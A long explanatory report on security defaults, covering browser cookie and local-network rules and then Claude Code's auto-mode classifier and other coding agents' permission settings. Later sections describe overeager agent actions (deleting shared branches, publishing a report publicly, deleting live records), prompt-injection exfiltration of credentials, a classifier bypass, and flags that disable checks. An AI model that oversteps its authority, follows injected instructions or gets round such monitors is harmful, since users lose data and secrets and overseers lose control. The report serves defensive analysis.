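A site can set a cookie's SameSite attribute to control when the browser sends the cookie back. *Cookie Legacy SameSite Policies*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, defines the attribute's values. Under Strict, the browser sends the cookie only with requests from the same site, while under None it also sends the cookie with requests from other sites.

Lax is a compromise in which the browser sends the cookie with requests from the same site, and also when the user moves there from another site, provided the request only fetches a page. Someone who follows a link from a friend's blog to a shop arrives logged in. But if the blog loads an "image" from the shop or submits a form to it, the browser leaves the cookie out.

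Chrome began treating cookies with no SameSite attribute as Lax by default instead of None. A forged request to change a webmail user's forwarding address would still reach the server, but without the cookie, so it would look like a request from someone who had not logged in.

A "site" in this rule is broader than an origin. A company's login page and its neglected forum may have different origins, but they count as one site if they share the domain company.com, so a forged request from the forum would still carry the login cookie.

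The main way to restore the old behaviour was for the developer setting the cookie to add SameSite=None. The developer also had to mark the cookie Secure, so that browsers would send it only over HTTPS. Advertising companies could do this as easily as anyone else, so the new default did little to stop tracking.

#### A rollout by percentages

The new behaviour first became available in Chromium in May 2019. Mike West of Google also described it in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards. By the end of September, developers could switch it on in Chrome to test their sites. In October, Google turned it on for half the users of Chrome's two earliest test versions, according to Google's *SameSite Updates*, a public log of the rollout.

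Google had planned to apply the rule in the more widely used Beta version that month, but delayed this by one release after feedback from users and business customers. The delay gave administrators time to test policies that preserved the old behaviour. Developers who followed Google's announcements had more than four months to prepare before the rule reached ordinary users.

Many developers still misunderstood when the new cookie rule would take effect. Chrome 80 came out on 4 February 2020 with the rule switched off, and Google began to enforce it for a small share of users in the week of 17 February. Digiday's *The Rundown* described developers who saw the later date and assumed that Google had postponed the change. Michael Kleber, a Google engineer, explained that the company controlled all "dangerous" rollouts by changing the fraction of users who received them.

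This method limits the damage from a mistake, because Google can reduce the fraction without releasing a new browser. It is less convenient for site owners, who may hear that customers can't log in but find that everything works on the office computer.

On 3 April, Google rolled the change back because of the pandemic, according to Chromium Blog's *Temporarily rolling back SameSite Cookie Changes* (2020). A later Chromium Blog post, *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020), explained that Google had wanted to keep essential services stable. West was blunter in a message to an IETF mailing list, quoted in Veditz's *Cookie-related status updates* (2020). He wrote that the rule had reached about 50% of users of the ordinary version and that Google had withdrawn it because of "some unexpected breakage at a particularly bad time".

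The pandemic explains the timing, but West's message suggests that some sites would have broken anyway. Google repeatedly mentions monitoring and feedback in its log but does not say how many sites broke, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem was.

Google announced the rollback the same day, which Microsoft did not do when it rolled back its macro block two years later. Google also gave nearly seven weeks' notice before resuming the rollout on 14 July. By 11 August, it had set the rollout target to 100% of users on Chrome 80 or later.

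#### Two minutes and five years

Google made one exception for logins. Some sites send users to another site to prove their identity, and that site returns them by submitting a form. The original site may need a cookie that it set just before the user left, so Chrome sends an unlabelled cookie with such a form if the cookie is no more than two minutes old. Users who take longer to log in, for example because they have to enter a code from their phone, could still have trouble.

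The exception also means that a hostile page could submit a forged form carrying a site's login cookie within two minutes of the site setting it, as long as submitting the form loads a full page. Google called the exception temporary, but the log, last updated in March 2021, gives no date for its removal.

Administrators had two other overrides. One restored the old behaviour for every cookie, and the other restored it only for domains on an administrator's list. In February 2020, Google promised to keep both for at least 12 months. Google removed the first in August 2021, but Chromium extended the second seven times, eventually to at least January 2025. Microsoft's *Revert to legacy SameSite behavior for cookies on specified sites (obsolete)* shows that Edge, which uses Chromium's code, supported the second override until version 132.

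The narrower override got the longer extension, which makes sense because a company with one old payroll system could exempt that system for years while its staff kept the new protection everywhere else.

Firefox tested the new default, but its ordinary releases still did not use it in 2025. In 2020, Veditz, who worked on Firefox's security, wrote that all users of Nightly, Firefox's earliest test version, had the new default. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, was tracking a number of sites that broke and had no date for ordinary users beyond "after COVID". It later copied the override for listed domains, which Mozilla's *LegacySameSiteCookieBehaviorEnabledForDomainList* dates to Firefox 96. Safari did not adopt the new default either, but it blocked third-party cookies outright, which covered many of the same requests.

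Chrome's larger user base probably explains the difference. Developers had to fix sites that broke in Chrome, but when a site broke only in Firefox, users might have switched browsers instead.

### Third-party cookies

A third-party cookie belongs to a site other than the one in the address bar. If a newspaper and a shoe shop both display images from the same advertising company, the browser can send that company's cookie from both pages. The company then knows that the same person visited both. Embedded videos and office software use these cookies too, often to recognise a user who has already logged in.

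In January 2020, Google announced that it intended to remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years, provided it first had replacements that met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers. The replacements, which it called the Privacy Sandbox, were meant to let a browser help select adverts and measure their results without giving advertisers a record of each person's browsing.

Apple and Mozilla restricted third-party cookies without waiting for replacements. Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in September 2019, and Safari began blocking all third-party cookies in March 2020. In 2022, Firefox began keeping a separate set of cookies for each site a user visited, so someone who visited two sites would look like two different people to an advertising company embedded in both.

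Google objected that blunt cookie blocking encouraged fingerprinting, in which a tracker recognises a browser from details such as its fonts and screen size. Users cannot change a fingerprint as easily as they can delete a cookie. This is a fair argument against relying on cookie blocking alone, but Apple and Mozilla had also started to restrict fingerprinting.

#### The advertisers and the regulator

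Advertising companies and publishers feared losing revenue if they could no longer recognise people across sites. They also suspected that Google would lose less. Google could still learn about people from its own services, including Search and YouTube, where many users have accounts.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) shared this concern and opened an investigation in January 2021. In February 2022, it accepted legally binding commitments from Google, which agreed not to remove the cookies until the CMA was satisfied that its competition concerns were resolved. Apple and Mozilla made no such commitments, and neither sold advertising across other companies' websites on Google's scale, so they mainly had to consider which pages would break.

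Google postponed the removal of third-party cookies from Chrome from 2022 to late 2023, then to the second half of 2024, and then to 2025. In January 2024, it began blocking them for 1% of Chrome users as a test. The following month, the IAB Tech Lab, an advertising industry standards body, reported that the Privacy Sandbox could not support most of the common advertising tasks it examined.

Google prepared several overrides for the wider block. It offered a deprecation trial to business software that used third-party cookies for purposes other than advertising. Sites that registered received a token that let them keep using these cookies for a limited time, and during a grace period they kept their access even if they had not installed the token. The trial was due to end on 27 December 2024, but Google told administrators that their own policies would last longer. Chrome would also grant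 temporary access in a few situations, depending on what the user had done.

Chrome never extended its default block on third-party cookies to the other 99% of users. In July 2024, Google abandoned its plan to remove the cookies and proposed asking users to choose instead. It dropped that prompt in April 2025. In October 2025, the CMA released Google from its commitments, and Google announced that it would retire most of the Privacy Sandbox. In March 2026, Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) still listed the removal of the Privacy Sandbox's programming interfaces as an upcoming change. Unless an administrator has set a policy, Chrome allows third-party cookies by default, and users can block them in its settings.

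Privacy advocates objected to Google's reversal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation accused the company of putting profit before privacy. The W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which had argued that third-party cookies had to be removed, worried that the decision would delay other browser makers' work on alternatives.

Google has mixed financial interests in third-party cookies. It sells adverts on other companies' sites, where the cookies are valuable, and on its own services, where it needs them less. By keeping the cookies, Google protected the first business, but removing them might have helped the second at competitors' expense. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Google's own revenue, the CMA's conditions or the weaknesses of the Privacy Sandbox contributed to the reversal.

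The contrast with SameSite is clearer because, after Chrome 80, a company could keep its old access by adding a label to its cookies. Removing third-party cookies would have ended that access permanently, and advertisers would have had to rebuild their systems around technologies they considered inadequate. Years of warning gave them time to oppose the change as well as prepare for it.

### Access to the local network

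For most of the web's history, a public website could send requests to devices on a visitor's home or office network. The same-origin policy usually hid the replies, but a request alone could do damage. A malicious page might tell a router to use an attacker's directory of internet addresses, and the router might then send the user to a fake copy of their bank's website. Rigoudy and Luo (2021) wrote in *Private Network Access update* that such attacks had affected hundreds of thousands of users.

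#### Private Network Access, 2020 to 2024

Under Google's first solution, eventually named Private Network Access, Chrome would stop pages that did not use HTTPS from contacting private devices. For other pages, Chrome would first send the device a preflight request, as in CORS, and send the actual request only if the device's response allowed it.

The first part could block legitimate sites' requests even if the sites moved to HTTPS. If a printer maker's support page used HTTP, for example, Chrome would block its request to the printer under the new rule. If the company moved the page to HTTPS, Chrome would still block the request, under an older rule that stops secure pages from fetching insecure content. The printer would need HTTPS too, but certificate authorities issue the necessary certificates only for public domain names, which most printers do not have.

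Google asked for feedback in November 2020 and planned to enforce the HTTPS rule in Chrome 92. After developers asked for more time, it postponed enforcement to Chrome 93 and then to Chrome 94, released in September 2021. It also set up a deprecation trial for sites that could not comply. By March 2023, Rigoudy and Luo had extended the trial to Chrome 116. Google also gave administrators a policy that let them ignore the rule indefinitely.

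The preflight requests caused more trouble. Chromium's *Intent to Ship*, a notice asking reviewers to approve the feature, warned that enforcing them overnight would probably cause "widespread breakage". Chrome therefore planned to send the requests at first but ignore the results, so that developers could see warnings before anything stopped working. Even this caused problems for some systems in Chrome 98, and Rigoudy and Luo (2022), in *Private Network Access*, announced a rollback in March 2022.

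Google later planned to start enforcement in Chrome 130. In October 2024, Chrome for Developers' *Private Network Access on hold* (2024) announced that compatibility problems had stopped this too. Hubert Chao, a Chrome engineer, later said the design's main weakness was that it required changes to the devices themselves. A company can update its website quickly, but the manufacturer of a ten-year-old router may never update it, or may no longer exist.

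#### A prompt instead of a preflight

The replacement, Local Network Access, asks for permission from the user instead of the device. In an example from WICG's draft specification, *Local Network Access*, Alice visits her printer manufacturer's support site, which tries to read the printer's diagnostic report. Her browser asks whether to allow this, and she accepts. Later, while she is reading a forum, a site she does not recognise requests the same access, and she refuses.

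The new design also lets an HTTPS page contact a printer that supports only HTTP, if the user grants permission and Chrome can tell beforehand that the request is going to a local device. If the page has wrongly labeled the destination as local, Chrome blocks the request.

Browser makers soon had another reason to act. In June 2025, researchers revealed that scripts from Meta and the Russian company Yandex had been passing information from web pages to the companies' apps on the same Android phone, so the apps could connect a person's browsing to their identity. The companies stopped just before the researchers published. Maya (2026), a Firefox engineer, said in a conference talk that about 5.8 million websites used Meta's script and about 3 million Yandex's.

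That same month, Chrome for Developers (2025) invited anyone with Chrome 138 to switch on the new prompt and report problems. Google also enabled it for half the users of its pre-release versions. Chromium estimated that at most 0.004% of page loads might still fall into the HTTPS trap. This estimate excludes visits where the user refused the prompt, or ignored it because they did not understand it.

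The prompt reached ordinary users with Chrome 142 in late 2025. Sites that still used HTTP could register for a temporary exemption, which Chromium later extended from Chrome 146 to Chrome 152. Administrators can permanently approve or block particular sites, or allow all of them. They could also opt out through a temporary policy, which Google planned to remove in Chrome 152.

The first version of the rule did not cover WebSockets, connections that stay open so a page and a server can exchange messages. Google planned to add them in Chrome 144 but delayed this to Chrome 147 because of holidays and concerns from businesses. When Chao asked for approval in February 2026, a reviewer, Mike Taylor, asked for measurements. He doubted that voluntary testing revealed much, since it depended on developers finding a blog post or an email.

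Chao replied in Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) that local WebSocket connections appeared in roughly 0.1% of page loads. He pointed out that this was the share that would need a prompt, not the share that would break. Another engineer added that half of Beta users already had the restriction and that Google could switch it off quickly if something went wrong. The reviewers approved the restriction in March.

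Chrome still had to close other ways around the prompt. Chrome Platform Status describes a later change to Background Fetch, a feature for large downloads that sites could have used to avoid the check.

#### Firefox and Safari

Firefox has adopted the prompt more cautiously. Mozilla started with Nightly users in August 2025 and then experimented in Beta. In the regular release, it first turned the prompt on for users who had chosen Strict tracking protection, presumably because they were more willing to accept some broken pages. Mozilla announced the prompt for everyone in the Firefox 150 release notes in April 2026 but removed the statement within about a day, according to LWN (2026), a free software news site. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), the prompt was then rolling out gradually in desktop versions 151 to 153, with Android to follow.

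Safari was further behind. *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* (Gower, July 2026) proposed the basic check for WebKit, Safari's engine, with a permission system that worked only in tests.

#### What users see

Chrome's prompt, as quoted in the University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission*, requests permission for a site to "Look for and connect to any device on your local network." This request makes sense on a printer's support page, but many come from sites where users do not expect them. Maya said that Citibank's site checked visitors' computers for signs of fraud, and that the resulting prompt "spooks some of our users". Reddit and Discord sometimes triggered prompts just by testing the internet connection.

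On one corporate network, where work moved between public and private servers, users saw so many prompts that someone reported a bug. Firefox remembered a decision for only an hour, so a person watching films from a home media server would have to keep answering the same prompt. Mozilla planned to extend the limit to 24 hours.

Van Ieperen's master's thesis, *Local Network Access Standard* (2026), found that the prompt mitigated traditional DNS rebinding, in which a hostile site points its own domain name at a local device so that the browser treats the device as part of the site. But Maya acknowledged that the prompt relied on "an untrained eye" to make the right decision. Private Network Access would have left that decision to the device instead of a user who might be confused by a bank's fraud check, but too few devices supported it.

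Some employers and universities have already told users how to answer the browser's local network prompt. When the prompt began to appear on SharePoint and OneDrive, the help desk at the University of the Fraser Valley in Canada published *SharePoint / OneDrive Prompt to Access Local Network*, which tells users to click Allow.

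## Claude Code's move from approval prompts to an automatic check

Coding agents ask for permission much more often than browsers do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), approval prompts required developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default so that a classifier model makes most of these decisions.

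### Prompts, then a sandbox

Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer, where it can use files, the command line and the network. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or going online. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls this "the simplest possible defense". The company thought it could work because most users were developers, who could read a command and judge the risk. An accounts clerk looking at an Excel macro could not judge the risk in the same way.

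A few harmless commands, such as `echo`, which prints text, ran without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Most others produced one. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows the command `npm test` with the description "Run the test suite" and asks whether to proceed. Besides Yes and No, the user can choose an answer that approves the command and saves an allow rule, a standing permission for later sessions in the same project.

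Users developed approval fatigue within weeks. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them had apparently stopped checking each step and were watching for signs of trouble instead.

In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox for the commands Claude Code runs on the command line. A sandboxed command could write only to the project folder and had no network access unless the user allowed it. The operating system enforced these limits, so Claude Code no longer had to ask about each command, and approval prompts fell by 84%. The sandbox needed both limits because a hijacked agent with open network access could send the user's private keys to an attacker, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to get back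 online.

The sandbox is still off by default. It covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not Claude's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages. It doesn't run directly on Windows. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless someone has changed a setting. This fallback is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a practical reason for not relying on the sandbox alone: users have to configure it for each new capability, and many tasks need access that it blocks.

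### How users had already changed the default

Users could also start Claude Code with the option `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which lets nearly every action run without a prompt. By the summer of 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in this bypass mode, according to Anthropic.

Many other users kept the prompts but wrote rules to avoid them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent, for the same reason that TeX Live's developers kept the interpreter texlua off their list. The share of users with handwritten rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

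By August, users were approving 97% of prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. The company compares the figure with the 61% approval rate for the plans that Claude presents before starting a larger task. But a user might reject a plan because it is a clumsy way to build a feature, and has little reason to reject a command like `npm test`. The allow rules are better evidence, because a developer who allows every Python command has deliberately given up reviewing them.

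### From preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview for its Team plan on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 7 August, it announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA* that the change took effect on schedule.

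At first, the new default did not apply to Enterprise customers or to developers who paid for Claude through Anthropic's programming interface or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change, although they could already turn on auto mode themselves. Microsoft had also given administrators time to prepare for its change to macros.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. By late November, auto mode was the default in Claude Code on every plan and provider, for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Anthropic's documentation lists two main exceptions. Sessions in organisations with a special configuration for US health data still start in Manual mode, the new name for the old default. Runs started by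 a script with nobody present also start in Manual mode, and in those runs Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it.

Vonk had been using auto mode since June, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) herote that he saw the August change differently because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Anthropic also had a commercial interest in moving those people to auto mode, because it wanted users to leave Claude working for hours on large tasks, which constant prompts made impossible. The company reported that auto mode users at its business customers produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Those users had chosen auto mode, so they may already have been more productive.

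### What auto mode checks

Auto mode checks each action in a fixed order, starting with rules written by the user or an administrator. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule produces a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. Claude Code enforces these rules itself, so the model cannot override them.

If no rule applies, Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic allows the edits because developers can review and reverse them with version control, which keeps a history of a project's code. Some files are exceptions, including Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that run when a user opens a terminal. Claude also has to ask the first time it tries to read a file outside the project.

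Most remaining actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which has two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same information and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the actions Claude has taken or proposes to take, and the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions. It does not receive Claude's explanations, because Claude might produce a persuasive excuse for a bad action. It also does not receive the contents of web pages or files Claude has read, because they might contain a prompt injection. A separate check scans those contents and adds a warning for Claude if they look suspicious.

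Without this material, the classifier can't always determine where Claude got a detail. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123, Claude may have looked up the job ID or invented it. Anthropic tried including more of the conversation, but the classifier then did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour. When it received only Claude's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

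By default, the classifier treats everything except the project folder and its linked online repositories as external. It then checks the action against lists of what to block or allow, and against the user's request. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. Claude found matching branches on a shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this, because the deletion can't be undone and the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

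The user can often lift a block by naming the exact action and what makes it dangerous. For the most serious category, which includes sending private code or passwords to an outside service, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic described a case in its own offices where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the upload and asked the user what to do.

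When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to showing prompts. Approving the action in the prompt turns auto mode back on. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block.

Anthropic has also changed what auto mode permits without changing its name. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reprints part of the March list, which blocked Claude from sending changes directly to a project's main branch because that would bypass review. By November, Anthropic allowed this by default, though the list of blocked actions had grown to more than 40 entries, some of them very specific. A developer who chose auto mode in March therefore had different permissions by November without choosing again.

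### Allow rules and repository settings

Because allow rules apply before the classifier runs, a rule permitting all Python commands would let Claude run any Python script unchecked. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that Anthropic considers broad enough to allow arbitrary code, including those for interpreters. The suspended rules stay in the user's settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

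Anthropic acknowledges that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still apply, and a command that matches one can include a harmful option that the user didn't anticipate. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, users can suspend all their shell rules in auto mode, but then nearly every shell command must wait for the classifier. TeX Live's maintainers had a similar problem with epstopdf.

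Claude Code also limits what a repository's settings can change. Claude Code reads settings from the user's home folder and the project folder, and those in the project folder may come from a stranger along with the code. Since version 2.1.142, it has ignored project settings that turn on auto mode. Hightower, who writes a newsletter about AI tools, notes that this is deliberate, because otherwise a cloned repository could turn on auto mode. For the same reason, Claude Code ignores classifier rules in project settings.

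Anthropic had already received reports of three vulnerabilities involving project settings between mid-2025 and January 2026, all of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer opened a stranger's repository to review a change, and Claude Code ran a command from the repository's settings file before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Word had run the Concept virus's AutoOpen macro in much the same way. Anthropic fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading those settings.

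Claude Code ignores project settings that would turn on auto mode, but this rule now seems to have an unintended effect. When Claude Code ignores such a setting, it uses the built-in default instead of the choice saved in the user's home folder. This was safe when the built-in default was Manual. Now that the default is auto mode, a developer who has chosen Manual would apparently start in auto mode after opening a repository with that setting, although a line at the bottom of the screen would show that auto mode was on.

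### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the change was an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it paid through a research company. The testers used Claude Code for coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then checked how auto mode handled the same commands.

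The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode alone stopped 800 and people alone stopped six. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

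Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding these testers to auto mode would have improved the result by only about half a percentage point. The testers stopped about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Some of the commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

The experiment may underestimate how careful developers are with their own work. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and a developer connected to a live database might read a deletion command more closely. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual, though they didn't know which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

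Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue well but isn't conclusive, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

The experiment also can't show whether auto mode is usable, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic had measured false alarms separately in March.

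### False alarms and missed actions

In the March tests, Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to help but had gone further than the user wanted. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

The classifier's first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage removed most of these false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic chose this compromise because frequent interruptions would have defeated the purpose of auto mode. Saltzer and Schroeder had accepted in 1975 that a protection has to be easy to use, and here the protection lost to ease of use can be measured.

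The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on about nine missed actions in a sample of 52. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All the cases came from Anthropic's own staff, whose projects and habits may differ from other users'. Anthropic also updated the classifier between March and August, so the August result of 89% isn't directly comparable.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might have said "Clean up the PR", and Claude might then have tried to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions to fix this, but each rewrite did more harm than good.

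#### Sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for how much harm Claude had caused and how clearly the user had requested it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted records in a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

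These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often Claude causes serious harm in ordinary use. The safety systems may also have flagged different kinds of session in the two modes. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example, the percentage of harmful ones would fall even if auto mode prevented no harm.

Users had also chosen their own mode. Auto mode was still a preview in May and June, and people who tried it may have worked on different projects or known more about the risks, so the comparison can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Assigning the default at random would have been a fairer test. Google already gave new Chrome defaults to a fraction of users at a time, which would allow such a test.

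#### Attacks by outside testers

Anthropic hired two outside organisations to attack auto mode. One of them, the AI safety group Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

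Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But without auto mode, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was already only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The result is good evidence that the models resisted these attacks, but it shows little about how much protection auto mode adds, because almost no attacks succeeded without it.

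### A best-effort check

Simon Willison, whose definition of an agent Pirch and colleagues used, objected to auto mode when it appeared in March. He remained unconvinced by protections that rely on AI because they are "non-deterministic by nature", so they can't be guaranteed to stop a particular action. He wanted a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on files and network connections. He also pointed out that auto mode let Claude install any software package already on a project's list, even though an attacker might have tampered with the package.

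In August, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He noted that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and he wanted independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to bypass auto mode. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) took this as further evidence that unattended agents need a sandbox.

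Anthropic reportedly told Rehberger that auto mode was a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and did not guarantee security. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, it said the real boundary was operating system isolation combined with limits on network access. Anthropic had taken a similar position in May, when it wrote in its article on containing Claude that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate" and therefore could not be the only protection.

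Anthropic and Willison therefore largely agree about what a classifier can do, but they disagree about the default. Claude Code turns on the best-effort check for everyone and leaves users to find and enable the sandbox themselves.

An Anthropic exercise supports Willison's preference. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee instructions to paste into Claude Code. The instructions hid a request to send the employee's cloud passwords to an outside server among ordinary steps. Claude sent the passwords in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that a classifier would have been unlikely to block the request, because it appeared to come from the user, but that network limits could have stopped the transfer. Auto mode now has a rule against sending secrets outside even if the user requests it, which should help in such cases.

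A sandbox can fail too if its limits are in the wrong place. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the transfer because Anthropic's address was on the approved list. Anthropic had to add a check on whose account a request was using.

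### Tighter for some users, looser for others

For developers who read every prompt carefully, the new default is looser. Anthropic wrote in its March article that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for them, and in August it still recommended personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. These developers can return to Manual mode with a keyboard shortcut or make it their default. They can also stay in auto mode and add ask rules for the commands that worry them most, although Claude can sometimes write a command in a form the rule doesn't match.

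Auto mode is stricter for developers who used to approve everything. It is also stricter for many who had rules broadly allowing Python or Node commands, because it suspends those rules.

Edits inside the project are less strictly controlled in auto mode than when users approved them one at a time, since neither a person nor the classifier checks most of them before they happen. Developers can still review the changes afterwards if they take the time. Sending private code to an outside service is harder, because users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In Manual mode, they could approve it by clicking Yes. The extra step resembles Microsoft's Unblock box.

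The new default applies only when nobody has chosen a mode, so it does not automatically reach the people with the least protection. The quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode did so because someone had chosen it. If that choice is in a user's personal settings, Claude Code may show a single prompt offering to switch to auto mode, which the user can decline. A developer who types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` at the start of each session still gets almost no checks.

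## Permission defaults in other agent tools

In August 2026, Anthropic made a classifier the default check in Claude Code but left users to turn on the sandbox themselves. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with a sandbox and asks the user about anything outside it, while a model that approves actions is optional. Cursor, a code editor built around agents, turns on both the sandbox and the model by default. GitHub Copilot, the agent in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), still relies mainly on approval prompts.

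### What a fresh installation allows

Vendors change these defaults often, so each row of the table below has its own date. The Codex row is based on OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The Copilot row is based on VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Cursor's settings appear in its *Run modes* and in Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a dated log of changes to Cursor's documentation.

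Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. The rows for OpenClaw and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, rely mostly on that survey. The name of the OpenClaw mode that removes prompts comes from OpenClaw's *Permission modes*. "Workspace" means the project folder open in the tool.

| Tool and date | Reading | Editing | Shell commands | Network | Who approves | Setting that removes checks |
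|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, September 2026 | Workspace | Workspace; asks elsewhere | Routine commands run in the sandbox | Off for commands; asks first | User | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` |
| Copilot in VS Code, November 2026 | Asks outside the workspace | Asks unless approval settings allow the edit | Common read-only commands run; asks about risky ones | Asks before fetching from a new site | User | `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` |
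| Cursor, June 2026 | Anywhere, without asking | Workspace, except protected files | Run in the sandbox where possible | Blocked in the sandbox | Classifier, then user | Run Everything mode |
| Gemini CLI, April 2026 | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | User | Not named in the survey |
| OpenClaw, April 2026 | Allowed inside its sandbox | Allowed inside its sandbox | Allowed inside its sandbox | Depends on its container | User | `full` mode |

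The survey's categories are broad. It groups Codex and Gemini CLI as "default-closed", meaning they deny every action until someone configures them, but Codex edits workspace files without asking. Gemini CLI may also ask less often than the table suggests.

Cursor lets its agent read files outside the workspace by default. This is less risky when commands have no network access, but Cursor blocks access only for commands in the sandbox. According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), requests to fetch a web page go to the classifier unless they are on an allowlist, so keeping a private file secret might depend on the classifier's accuracy.

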